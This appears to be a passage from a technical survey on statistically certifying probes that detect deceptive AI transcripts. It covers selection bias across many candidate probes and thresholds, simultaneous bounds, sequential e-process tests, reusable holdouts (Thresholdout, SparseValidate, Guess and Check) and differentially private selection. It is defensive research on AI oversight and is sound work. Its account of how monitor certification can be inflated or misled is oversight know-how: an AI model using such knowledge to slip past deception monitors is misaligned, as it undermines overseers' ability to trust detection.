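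$$\eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{M(1+G)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the total error chance. Their theorem requires the $M$ policies to be fixed without looking at any certification outcomes. A technical condition also requires each pass mark to lie at least one count beyond the expected number at the limit, because the error rate can differ between diseases in a group.

Squamous-cell carcinoma did not get a certificate at a 5% limit, even though none of its 42 cases received a harmful action. With $\eta \approx 0.000037$, the upper limit on its true error rate is 21.6%. The number of tests only partly explains this result, because a single policy named in advance, with the full 5% error chance, would still get an upper limit of 6.9%. That policy would need 59 error-free cases to pass, while the joint procedure would need 199.

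Passing the safety tests also guarantees nothing about other scores used to choose a winner. Li and Yu pick the passing policy with the lowest loss on the safety data, and point out that this loss has no guarantee. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, avoid this by bounding usefulness together with safety. They use one split to train the model, a second to fix a grid of threshold pairs and all the targets, and a third, used only once, to certify. For every pair on the grid, the certificate bounds the error rate among accepted outputs, the share of outputs accepted and the net value of the system. The procedure returns the passing pair with the highest guaranteed value, or "INFEASIBLE" if none passes. A team choosing the certified probe with the fewest false alarms would likewise need a false-alarm bound that covers every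 probe it could have chosen.

### When splitting beats a simultaneous bound

A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of labels. Suppose the team has 200 deceptive transcripts and 50 probes. It can choose a probe on 100 transcripts and certify it on the other 100, or it can use all 200 for both steps and certify with the simultaneous bound. The table shows the bounds for typical numbers of hits.

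| Pool of 50 probes | Split in half | Simultaneous bound on all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| All catch 80%, with independent errors | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| All catch 80%, and are nearly identical | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| One catches 90%, the others 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The simultaneous bound does well in the first row because luck improves the winner's score, which offsets much of the correction. In the other rows, luck adds little to the winner's score, so the correction loosens the bound more than the larger sample tightens it.

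The normal approximation gives a rough boundary between these cases. Let $s$ be the standard error from all the transcripts and $\rho$ the correlation between equally good probes' errors. The simultaneous bound for 50 probes is typically $(3.09 - 2.25\sqrt{1-\rho})\,s$ below the true sensitivity. Splitting the transcripts in half gives a bound that is $1.645\sqrt2\,s$, or $2.33s$, below it. The two bounds are equal when $\rho$ is about 0.88. At that correlation, two probes with 80% sensitivity disagree on roughly 4% of deceptive transcripts. Splitting gives the better bound only when the probes are more similar than this.

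If one probe is clearly best, splitting is better as long as certification gets more than about 28% of the transcripts and the rest are enough to identify it. Splitting also lets a team that already has data for choosing probes use all its new labels for certification.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) propose PS-DME, another way to avoid splitting the data, in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*. It lets a team choose any subset of $K$ models by any rule, even an unrecorded one, and evaluate the chosen models on the data used to choose them. It bounds each chosen model's whole distribution of scores, such as response times, by adding a margin to every point on the observed distribution. The margin comes from e-values, measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the hypothesis being tested is true. The team must know the list of $K$ models, and the margin widens as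 the chosen subset gets smaller relative to $K$.

The method's formula makes this margin large for a team that keeps one of fifty probes at a 5% error rate. PS-DME then gives a narrower band than splitting only if splitting would leave less than about 34% of the data for evaluation. A plain Bonferroni correction over all fifty probes gives a narrower band than PS-DME. If the team keeps 25 of the fifty, PS-DME is slightly narrower than either the Bonferroni correction or an equal split.

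However, PS-DME then gives a weaker guarantee. It controls the false coverage rate, the expected share of chosen models whose bands are wrong. If a team keeps ten models, a 5% rate allows up to a 50% chance that at least one of the ten bands is wrong. If the team then deploys the model that looks best, that model's band may be a wrong one.

### Thresholds are candidates too

Even a team with only one probe can introduce selection by trying several thresholds. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues found this mistake in many published privacy audits (*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, October 2026). Differential privacy is a guarantee that changing one record barely changes the distribution of a procedure's output. An auditor tests it by training a model many times with and without a particular record, then guessing from a score whether the record was included.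 The error rates of these guesses give a lower bound on how much the training procedure reveals.

Many auditors tried several score thresholds and reported the one with the highest bound, without correcting for the choice. Dorseuil and colleagues explain that this favours thresholds where noise in the estimated error rates raises the bound. Some auditors defended the practice by pointing out that every threshold on the theoretical Gaussian curve implies the same leakage, but Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this is true of the exact error rates, not the estimates. The uncorrected audits they reanalysed contradicted correct privacy guarantees up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower.

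Their remedies also apply to probes. A team can choose the threshold on separate data, or fix a grid of thresholds in advance and divide the error chance among them. With K-fold selection, it chooses a threshold on one part of the data, computes a bound on the rest, repeats this for all $K$ parts and reports the highest bound, giving each an error chance of $\gamma/K$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers every possible threshold at once by subtracting

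$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

from the observed sensitivity, where $\gamma$ is the error chance and $n$ the number of deceptive transcripts. For 100 transcripts and a 5% error chance, this margin is 12.2 points, so 88 hits give a bound of about 0.76 at whichever threshold the team picks. That is slightly better than the Bonferroni bound for a grid of 50 thresholds. But the margin stays the same at the extremes, which makes it poor for false alarms. With 100 honest transcripts and no false alarms, it allows a false positive rate of up to 12%, while the exact bound for a fixed threshold allows 3%.

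Some ways of setting a threshold need no correction. Suppose the team commits in advance to the threshold that flags exactly 88 of 100 deceptive transcripts. The number of hits is then fixed rather than binomial, but if scores have no ties, the true sensitivity at that threshold follows a beta distribution whose 5% point is 0.813, the same as the ordinary exact bound. Dorseuil and colleagues note the equivalent result for false positives. If a team sets its threshold to flag exactly 10 of 1,000 honest transcripts, it can use those same transcripts to conclude with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is at most about 1.7%, without collecting new ones. This doesn't work if the team looks at several thresholds and picks the one with the best balance of hits and false alarms.

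A fixed-sequence test also avoids the correction when the team has a target. To certify 75% sensitivity with few false alarms, the team starts at a low threshold that flags almost everything and raises it step by step. Each threshold with at least 83 hits out of 100 passes at the full 5% level, and the team keeps the last one before the first failure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari include this kind of test among their tools for choosing the search filter that sends the fewest documents to human reviewers. Because the test stops at the first failure, it suits unrelated probes less well. If the first probe fails, the team can't go on to test the next one, even if it is good.

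### Trying again after a failure

After a failed test, a redesigned probe needs fresh certification labels. Even then, the risk of a false certificate grows with each attempt. If ten inadequate probes each have a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance of at least one false certificate is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

That figure is a worst case. Retrying is most likely to produce a false certificate when all the probes are slightly too weak. With a target of 75% and 100 fresh transcripts per attempt, a probe just below the target passes 3.8% of the time, so ten such probes give a 32% chance of a false certificate. A probe that catches only 65% almost never reaches the 83 hits needed to pass, and ten of them give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false certificate.

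The team can limit its total risk of error to 5% by dividing that budget among its attempts. It could plan for ten attempts and allow each a 0.5% chance of error. If it doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can allow attempt $i$ a chance of $5\%/(i(i+1))$, which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts the team makes. By the union bound, the total risk stays within 5% even if each new probe depends on earlier failures, provided that every attempt uses fresh transcripts. Under this schedule, the pass mark rises from 84 hits on the first attempt to 86 on the second, 87 on the third and 89 on the tenth.

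The budget has to count every attempt, including failed ones. If a company publishes only its successful tenth certificate, outsiders can't tell that it should have met the stricter standard.

Teams may also want to check their results while labels are still arriving. An ordinary bound doesn't allow this, because each check is another chance for a bad probe to pass by luck. An e-process allows it by working like a running bet against the hypothesis that the probe catches at most 75% of deceptive transcripts. The team starts with a capital of 1. Each hit multiplies the capital by $q/0.75$ and each miss by $(1-q)/0.25$, where $q$ is some higher sensitivity, fixed in advance. With $q = 0.9$, the factors are 1.2 and 0.4. For a probe at exactly 75%, the average factor is $0.75 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 1$, so the bet is fair. For a worse probe, the bet loses money on average.

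Ville's inequality caps the chance that capital in such a game ever reaches $1/\alpha$ at $\alpha$. The team can therefore check after every transcript and certify the probe as soon as its capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of error overall. Seventeen hits in a row would be enough. A probe with 90% sensitivity would need about 41 transcripts on average. A probe with 80% sensitivity would need at least about 430, even with the best choice of $q$, and with $q = 0.9$ the capital would usually shrink. A team can spread its starting capital over several values of $q$.

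### Adding candidates while the test runs

Running bets also allow a team to propose new probes in the middle of a test. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove this for claims about how neural networks compute. Candidate $j$ receives a weight $\omega_j$ when the search proposes it, and the weights may never add up to more than 1. Only results collected after a candidate's proposal count towards its evidence $E_j$. The team certifies the claim when

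$$\sum_j \omega_j E_j \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The theorem allows any number of candidates and any search procedure, including one that learns from earlier results. The reasoning is like dividing a starting capital of 1 among many bets. If every candidate is inadequate, each bet is fair or losing from the moment it begins, so the total is too, and Ville's inequality applies to it. Each bet can count only results that arrive after it begins. Otherwise, a search could propose a candidate that had already happened to do well, and its bet would begin with a guaranteed profit.

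This means a failed candidate probe needn't end the test. The team can study the probe's misses, propose a repaired version and give it part of the remaining weight. The transcripts used to design the repair don't count for the new probe, but every later transcript can count for both probes.

The total certifies only that at least one candidate is good enough. That suits the claims He and colleagues test, such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer" (attention heads are components that move information between words). But a safety team needs to certify the particular probe it will deploy, so that probe's own weighted evidence $\omega_j E_j$ should reach $1/\alpha$. The same argument covers this stricter rule, because a false certificate would require the combined bets on the inadequate probes to reach $1/\alpha$.

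Later candidates need more evidence, but the number of transcripts required rises slowly. With weights of $1/(j(j+1))$ for the $j$-th probe, the evidence threshold is 40 for the first probe, 600 for the fifth and 51,000 for the fiftieth. To show that it catches more than 75% of deceptive transcripts, a probe with 90% sensitivity would need roughly 51 such transcripts after it was proposed if it were the first candidate, 88 if it were the fifth and 150 if it were the fiftieth.

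He et al. ran their certificates on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads was sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 live tests per claim. Every certified set also passed its threshold on separate validation data. Weighting all the possible sets equally, of which there were up to $10^{26}$, would have increased the typical number of tests by a factor of 3.4. In tests on smaller models where the best set was half a point below the threshold, relying on the best observed score led to a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

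The large-model audits show that weighting candidates by their order in a search can save many tests. The researchers registered every candidate set before the first live test, so the audits do not show how the method performs when a team keeps proposing new candidates in response to failures, although the theorem covers that case.

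## Thresholdout, a holdout set that can be queried repeatedly

A running test counts only the transcripts that arrive after a candidate's proposal, so every repaired probe uses up new labels. A reusable holdout doesn't require new labels for each repair. The team keeps one fixed set of labelled cases that only an algorithm can read, submits candidates to the algorithm, and may use each answer to design the next candidate. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) supplied most of the theory, and the paper on holdout reuse by Dwork and colleagues then turned it into a practical algorithm, Thresholdout.

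The motivating example for Thresholdout is Freedman's paradox. In 1983, the statistician David Freedman simulated data in which none of the explanatory variables was related to the outcome. He kept the variables that looked significant, fitted a regression to them on the same data, and got a model that appeared to explain the outcome. In *The reusable holdout*, a Google blog post, Hardt (2015) gives the example of starting with hundreds of foods, discarding those that show no positive correlation with blood pressure, and using the rest to explain blood pressure.

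The same thing can happen with probes. Suppose a team has 200 worthless probes, each of which flags any deceptive transcript with probability one half. The team learns every probe's exact score on the same 200 held-out transcripts, reverses the probes that scored below 50%, and lets all 200 vote. Each probe is now about 2.8 points better than chance on these transcripts, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined probe flags about 79% of the held-out transcripts but only 50% of new ones. Picking the best of the 200 probes instead would have inflated the score by only about 10 points.

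A correction for 200 candidates doesn't cover the combined probe, which wasn't one of them. Depending on the scores, the team could have built any of $2^{200}$ different votes. Dwork and colleagues point out that a single round of adaptive choice is enough to make exact held-out averages unreliable. Fresh data for every round would solve the problem, but splitting the data across ten rounds would leave only a tenth for each.

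### How Thresholdout answers a query

A query is a function $\phi$ that gives each record a number between 0 and 1, and the team wants its average over the population, $\mathcal{P}[\phi]$. To measure a probe's sensitivity, the team uses deceptive transcripts as the records and sets $\phi$ to 1 when the probe flags a transcript and 0 otherwise. Thresholdout uses a training set, which the team can inspect freely, and a holdout set, which it can't. It also uses a threshold $T$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a budget $B$. Its noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has an average absolute value equal to its scale.

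1. Thresholdout draws noise $\gamma$ with scale $2\sigma$ and sets a working threshold of $T + \gamma$.
2. When a query arrives, it first checks the budget. If the budget is used up, it gives no further answers.
3. Otherwise, it computes the query's mean on the training set and on the holdout set. It draws new noise $\eta$ with scale $4\sigma$ and checks whether the two means differ by more than $T + \gamma + \eta$.
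4. If they don't, it returns the training mean, and the budget stays the same.
5. If they do, it returns the holdout mean plus noise $\xi$ with scale $\sigma$, takes 1 off the budget and draws a new $\gamma$.

With $T = 0.04$, if a probe catches 90% of the training transcripts and 88% of the holdout transcripts, Thresholdout would usually return 90%. The team learns only that the two scores are close. If the probe caught 78% of the holdout transcripts instead, Thresholdout would return roughly 78%, and the team would use up one of its allowed disagreements. The noise in step 3 stops the team from working out the exact holdout mean by submitting slightly different queries until the answer switches.

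The introduction to the holdout paper instead describes step 5 as returning the training mean plus noise. This must be a mistake, because the algorithm box and the proof both use the holdout mean, as does the journal version by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, *The reusable holdout*. Adding noise to the training mean wouldn't correct a score that had just failed the check.

### Where privacy enters

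A procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two holdout sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $O$,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in O].$$

Replacing one of $n$ records changes a query's mean by at most $1/n$. With noise of scale $\sigma$, that change alters the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{1/(\sigma n)}$. Each disagreement therefore adds $1/(\sigma n)$ to $\varepsilon$ for the noisy answer and the same again for the noisy comparison. Agreements add nothing, so the total for a budget of $B$ disagreements is $2B/(\sigma n)$ however many agreements there are.

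Differential privacy survives any further processing, so if the team sees the holdout only through Thresholdout's answers, the next probe it designs is also a private function of the holdout, however it uses those answers. If one transcript had been different, the team would have been almost as likely to design the same probe. Fitting the particular transcripts in the holdout can therefore account for little of the probe's score. Dwork and colleagues prove that if $\varepsilon$ is at most $\tau$, the probe's holdout mean exceeds its true mean by $\tau$ or more with probability at most $3e^{-\tau^2 n}$. For a probe fixed in advance, the corresponding bound is $e^{-2\tau^2 n}$.

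The accuracy theorem combines this result with limits on the noise. The team chooses a tolerance $\tau$, an error chance $\beta$ and a maximum number of queries $m$, then sets $T = 3\tau/4$ and $\sigma = \tau/(96\ln(4m/\beta))$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth as long as fewer than $B$ queries have overfitted, meaning that their training mean is more than $\tau/2$ from the truth. Putting these settings into the theorem's simpler condition on the size of the holdout gives

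$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4m/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

The required holdout size grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, so a large enough holdout can answer an enormous number of them. Disagreements require far more data. Under a second condition, the required size grows with the square root of the number of disagreements, $\sqrt{B}$, instead of $B$, which is why Hardt writes that the number of uses grows roughly as the square of the holdout's size. However, the second condition's constants are so large that, for a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, it allows a smaller holdout only above about 29,000 disagreements.

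### What happened on random labels

To test the algorithm, Dwork and colleagues updated Freedman's simulation. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. No classifier can be right more than half the time on this data.

The simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label on the training set and the holdout. She kept the attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least $1/\sqrt{n} = 0.01$ in size. She then took the $k$ remaining attributes with the largest training correlations, added them up, each with the sign of its correlation, and predicted the label from the sign of the total. She measured this classifier's accuracy on the same holdout.

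With 500 attributes, accuracy on the ordinary holdout averaged more than 63% over 100 runs. Accuracy on the training set was the same, so comparing the two wouldn't have revealed the problem. A short calculation explains the 63%. About 5% of the 10,000 useless attributes, or roughly 500, pass both filters by chance. Their average correlation on the holdout is about 0.015, and combining all 500 gives the right sign for 63% of those records.

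When the analyst could query the holdout only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy differed from the true accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, the threshold the researchers had set. For a useless attribute, the training and holdout correlations seldom differ by more than 0.04, so Thresholdout mostly returned the training correlation, and the analyst learned little about the holdout while selecting attributes. When the finished classifier did well on the training data but not on the holdout, Thresholdout reported the holdout accuracy with a little noise.

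A second experiment tested whether the analyst could still find real patterns through Thresholdout, since a method could avoid false discoveries by never finding anything. The researchers gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, so that a classifier using only those 20 would be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier. Neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap would have fixed the original problem, because both use the same data to choose the attributes and to judge the result.

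### SparseValidate and counting histories

The second algorithm, SparseValidate, truthfully answers any yes-or-no question the team asks about the holdout, without adding noise. For example, the team could ask, "Does this probe flag at least 240 of the 300 transcripts?" SparseValidate limits both the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers.

Its guarantee comes from description length, the number of bits the holdout has revealed. Suppose the team has received $k$ bits. There are at most $2^k$ histories it could have seen. Once the history is fixed, so is the next probe, because the team had nothing else from the holdout to base it on. If any fixed inadequate probe passes the next test with probability at most $\beta$, the union bound gives

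$$\Pr[\text{the probe the team actually submits passes wrongly}] \le 2^k\beta.$$

If the team makes random choices, the same argument applies to each possible outcome of those choices. In the voting example, the team needed only one bit per probe to record whether its score was above or below half. That makes 200 bits, and no realistic $\beta$ is small enough for $2^{200}\beta$ to be a useful bound.

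Limiting the number of "yes" answers makes the count much smaller. Before question $i$, the number of histories with at most $B$ of them is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{\min(i-1,B)} \binom{i-1}{j},$$

which grows like a power of $i$ instead of doubling with each question. For 50 questions with at most two "yes" answers, it is 1,226 before the last question, compared with $2^{49}$ for unrestricted answers.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the system proposes $K$ modifications and learns only which one, if any, was accepted. If $p$ modifications have been accepted before round $t$, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories, and the method divides its allowed chance of error among them.

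Counting histories works for short answers, such as a single bit, even if the answer depends entirely on one record. Differential privacy rules out that dependence but allows long answers, such as a list of numbers. Dwork and colleagues introduce a measure called max-information that covers both methods, so a team can use some private answers and some short ones and still bound the total risk.

### What has to be true of the data and the candidates

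A team can submit any kind of probe to either algorithm, however complicated, including one that an AI system wrote after seeing every earlier answer. This is an advantage over the joint certificates that need a finished list of candidates.

Thresholdout places stricter conditions on the data. Its theorem assumes that the holdout records are independent draws from the population, so near-duplicates are a problem here too. Each query must also be an average over records, where each record contributes a number between 0 and 1. Sensitivity at a fixed threshold qualifies, but AUROC doesn't, because it compares pairs of records. SparseValidate accepts questions about AUROC or anything else, if the team can calculate how often a fixed bad probe would pass.

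Finally, all access to the holdout must go through the algorithm, including any access before the first query. A probe that has memorised the 300 holdout transcripts and flags nothing else catches all of them and none of the training transcripts. Because the scores differ, Thresholdout reports a sensitivity of about 100%, when the true figure is about zero. If the probe has memorised both sets, both scores are 100%, and Thresholdout returns that figure without using any of the budget.

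In both cases, the algorithm limits what its own answers reveal, as designed, but the probe got its information about the holdout elsewhere. SparseValidate has the same weakness, because the $2^k$ histories don't include bits that leaked before the first question. Sun and colleagues explicitly require the evaluation set to be independent of the development data, the initial system and the proposer's randomness. A team that trained some of its candidates on the holdout, or discarded the weakest after scoring them on it, can't restore the guarantee by switching to Thresholdout afterwards.

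### A study with 300 deceptive transcripts

Suppose a team wants to test up to 50 probes on the same deceptive transcripts, redesigning the probes as it goes. It wants 95% confidence that every answer is within 10 percentage points of the true sensitivity. The theorem's condition gives the number of transcripts the team would need.

| Probes | Budget of disagreements | Tolerance | Deceptive transcripts needed |
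|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 points | 673,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 points | 318,000 |
| 50 | 1 | 10 points | 1.27 million |
| 50 | 5 | 10 points | 6.4 million |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 points | 8.7 million |

With 300 transcripts and 50 probes, the smallest tolerance the theorem supports is 6.5, so it guarantees only that each answer is within 6.5 of the truth. Sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, so the team can't learn anything about any probe's sensitivity from this guarantee. Even a tolerance of 1, the full width of the scale, would take about 12,700 transcripts.

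Dwork and colleagues allow a one-sided version that reacts only when the training score is too high, which is the error a safety team worries about. This saves budget when the training score is too low, but it doesn't shrink the constants enough to matter here.

Counting the possible histories of test results works far better at this scale. Suppose the team wants to certify a sensitivity above 75%. It submits its probes one at a time, learns only whether each one passed, and stops at the first pass. The team runs another test only if every earlier probe failed, so there is only one possible history before each attempt. Fifty attempts therefore need the same correction as fifty probes fixed in advance, which is an error chance of 0.1% for each.

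The pass mark at the 5% level would be 238 hits out of 300 for a single probe, and it rises to 248 with 50 attempts. A probe that truly catches 85% of deceptive transcripts would reach 248 almost nine times in ten. Dividing the transcripts into 50 fresh batches would leave six for each probe. A probe with 75% sensitivity gets all six about 18% of the time, so even a perfect score would not be enough to pass. When a probe passes on the full set, the team can report the exact lower bound for its number of hits at the 0.1% level.

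This plan allows repeated tests on one certification split, but only if the team fixes the number of attempts and the pass mark beforehand and does not read the missed transcripts. Telling the team each probe's exact score would also weaken the guarantee, because each score can take 301 values and so multiplies the number of possible histories by 301. After 15 exact scores, the union bound would be too loose to certify 75% sensitivity, even for a probe that caught all 300 transcripts.

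### Guarantees that follow the actual error

Thresholdout performs much better in simulations than its theorem guarantees. In the experiment with random labels, the holdout had 10,000 records and the analyst asked about each of 10,000 attributes. Even with a budget of 1, the theorem would have supported only a tolerance of 1.4, or 140 percentage points. The researchers used smaller settings than the proof requires, and the answers were still accurate to about 4 percentage points.

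Part of the gap comes from loose constants, and the rest from requiring the theorem to hold even against an analyst who deliberately tries to overfit. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) worked on both parts in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, first released in 2019. They started by tightening the constants. For 50 probes, 300 transcripts and a budget of 1, their bound for Thresholdout gives a tolerance of about 1.8 at its best settings, instead of 6.5. That is still useless, and a tolerance of 10 points would take nearly 100,000 transcripts. They also mention that other researchers adapted Thresholdout to AUROC, with bounds that need "unrealistically large" datasets.

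To see how much the proved limits on error could be tightened, they looked for the queries that would cause the largest errors. For a simpler method that adds normally distributed noise to every answer, their attack produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of the limit, so that limit can't be far above the true worst case. For Thresholdout, the attack's errors fell far short of the limit and the gap grew with the number of queries, so either the limit is loose or nobody has found the most damaging queries.

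In the researchers' main simulations, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 queries to within 10 points whenever it had more than 5,000 records. This is less reassuring for a team that redesigns its probe after every answer, because most of the simulated queries were random and only about 200, at positions 4, 9, 16 and so on, were hard adaptive ones. The researchers had also tuned each method's settings to this pattern. In real use, a team couldn't observe the error, since that requires knowing the true averages.

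Their solution, Guess and Check, turns good behaviour of this kind into a proved interval.

1. The team divides its data into a guess set and a holdout. Any method it likes, including Thresholdout, uses the guess set to propose an answer and a margin $\tau_i$ for query $i$.
2. The algorithm computes the holdout's answer and a margin $\tau_h$ for it at error chance $\beta_i$.
3. If the two answers differ by at most $\tau_i - \tau_h$, the algorithm releases the guess and its margin unchanged.
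4. If not, it counts a failure and releases the holdout's answer, rounded coarsely enough to limit what it reveals but finely enough for $\tau_i$ to remain valid.

The guarantee comes from counting histories, as in SparseValidate. After $f$ failures, with answers rounded to steps of $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_f$, the error chance for query $i$ is

$$\beta_i = \frac{\beta\,c_{i-1}\,c_f}{\binom{i-1}{f}\prod_{j=1}^{f}(1/\gamma_j)}, \qquad c_j = \frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2}.$$

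The binomial coefficient counts the places where the failures could have occurred, and the product counts the rounded answers the team could have received. A confirmed guess reveals very little, so the intervals stay narrow as long as the guesses are good. The guessing method needs no proof of its own, because bad guesses widen the intervals but don't make them invalid.

In the simulations, Guess and Check answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best proved bounds allow for the noise-adding method. With about 2,000 records or more, it also beat simple alternatives such as splitting the data. In one test with 30,000 records, 4 of 40,000 guesses failed, and the proved margin was almost always less than twice the actual error.

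The method also gives usable, if wide, intervals for the study of 50 probes. The guesses can come from the team's selection data, which leaves all 300 transcripts for checking. If no guess fails, the basic formula puts the holdout's margin at about 14 points by the fiftieth probe, and the released interval has to be at least that wide. One earlier failure, with the answer rounded to the nearest 5 points, raises the margin to about 19 points. Rogers and colleagues give a sharper formula that helps when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. A team that only needs to certify one probe, rather than estimate the rate for every probe, gets a tighter bound from pass-or-fail answers.

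## Choosing a probe with differential privacy and the conditions on the candidate list

Thresholdout and Guess and Check report scores. A team that only wants to know which probe on a list is best can instead use private selection, which releases just the winner's name and chooses the winner with a randomised rule that no single transcript influences much. Private selection requires the team to fix the list of candidates first, whereas Thresholdout accepts any probe at any time.

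Take fifty probes with fixed thresholds and $n$ deceptive transcripts that played no part in training them. Let $h_k$ be the number of transcripts that probe $k$ flags. Simply choosing the probe with the most hits isn't private, because replacing one transcript can switch the winner when two probes are nearly tied. The general definition of differential privacy adds a small allowance $\delta$ to the one given for Thresholdout:

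$$\Pr[A(S)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(S')\in O] + \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0$ this is the earlier definition, called pure differential privacy.

### The exponential mechanism

The standard rule is the exponential mechanism, which picks probe $k$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp(\varepsilon h_k/2)}{\sum_j \exp(\varepsilon h_j/2)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a probe with one more hit than another is about 5% more likely to be chosen, and a probe with ten more hits is 65% more likely. Replacing one transcript changes each $h_k$ by at most 1, so the numerator and denominator of a probe's selection probability each change by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The probability then changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, as pure differential privacy requires.

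A team can get the same rule by adding random Gumbel noise with scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each hit count and choosing the probe with the highest noisy count, as *Differentially Private Selection using Smooth Sensitivity* (2025) notes. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that noise has a standard deviation of about 26 hits. Exponentially distributed noise gives a different rule, permute-and-flip, as *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise* (2021) proves. The expected result of permute-and-flip is never worse than that of the first rule.

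Noise can make the rule miss the top scorer. For hit rates and a list of $K$ probes, the expected loss has a limit that grows only with $\ln K$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score} - \text{chosen probe's score}] \le \frac{2\ln K}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The mechanism's probabilities maximise $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\mathbb{E}[h]$ plus their entropy, and the entropy of a choice among $K$ probes is between 0 and $\ln K$. Always choosing the top scorer has zero entropy, so it gives $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}h_{\max}$. Therefore $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\mathbb{E}[h] + \ln K \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}h_{\max}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

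For $K = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.78 with 100 transcripts and 0.008 with 10,000. The last column of the table shows how often the mechanism would select the one probe that catches 90% of transcripts over 49 others that catch 70%, if every probe got its expected number of hits.

| Deceptive transcripts | Expected loss in score, at most | Average selection inflation, at most | Chance of choosing the 90% probe |
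|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 points | 10.5 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | 7.8 points | 10.5 points | over 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 10.5 points | almost 100% |

With 100 transcripts, the mechanism does little better than picking a probe at random, which would find the best one 2% of the time.

### Why a stable choice can't rely much on luck

The limit on inflation comes from a swapping argument. If one transcript $x$ in the selection data were replaced with a fresh one before the choice, privacy would keep every probe almost as likely to win, so the chance that the winner flags $x$ would change by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The winner would then have been chosen without $x$, so $x$ would be a fresh test for it. Averaging over all transcripts shows that the winner's expected score is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its expected true sensitivity. Dwork and colleagues give a limit of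 $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$ on the average gap between score and true sensitivity in either direction, which is 0.105 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$. The limit doesn't depend on the number of probes or transcripts.

The actual inflation is usually much smaller. With fifty equally good, independent 80% probes and 100 transcripts, the score of the probe the mechanism picks is inflated by about 0.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the top scorer, because the pick is nearly random. With 10,000 transcripts, the mechanism follows the scores closely and reduces the inflation only from 0.9 points to between 0.6 and 0.7.

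A limit on the average can't certify a particular choice, because that choice may be worse than average. Under the high-probability bound behind Thresholdout, the chance that the chosen probe's score is 10 or more points too high is at most $3e^{-0.01n}$ for $n$ transcripts. This bound falls below 5% at about 410 transcripts, but at 100 it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. The generalisation error it limits is separate from the loss in score caused by the noise.

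For one choice from a fixed list, a simultaneous bound does better than the private method. With fifty probes and 10,000 transcripts, it needs a margin of only 1.9 points at 95% confidence, and the team can keep the top scorer. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces the private method's inflation but increases its loss in score, and the limits on the two add up to at least about 5.6 points in this example, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Rogers and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with repeated queries, where proved bounds for noisy answers beat plain sample splitting only when both the dataset and the number of adaptive rounds were large.

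Private selection is more useful if the transcripts are confidential, such as real users' conversations, or if the choice is one step in a longer private analysis.

### What the list has to satisfy

The guarantee fails if the list depends on the protected transcripts. Suppose a team scores 500 probes on them, keeps the top 50 and runs the exponential mechanism on those. Replacing one transcript could push a probe off the shortlist, and its chance of being chosen would fall to zero, which violates pure differential privacy for every $\varepsilon$. The team can build the shortlist from other data, or make the shortlisting private too and add its $\varepsilon$ to the total. It could also skip the shortlist, since with 10,000 transcripts, going from 50 candidates to 500 raises the limit on the loss only from 0.8 to 1.2 points.

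Even one tuned setting can make a candidate list depend on the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, tuned a simple classifier on 40 synthetic points, then added eight outliers and tuned it again. Without the outliers, raising the setting made the classifier worse, but with them, the best value was about 8. Somebody who saw only the chosen value could guess whether the outliers were in the data. If a team tunes its probes on the protected transcripts before adding those probes to the list, the list can reveal information about the transcripts in the same way.

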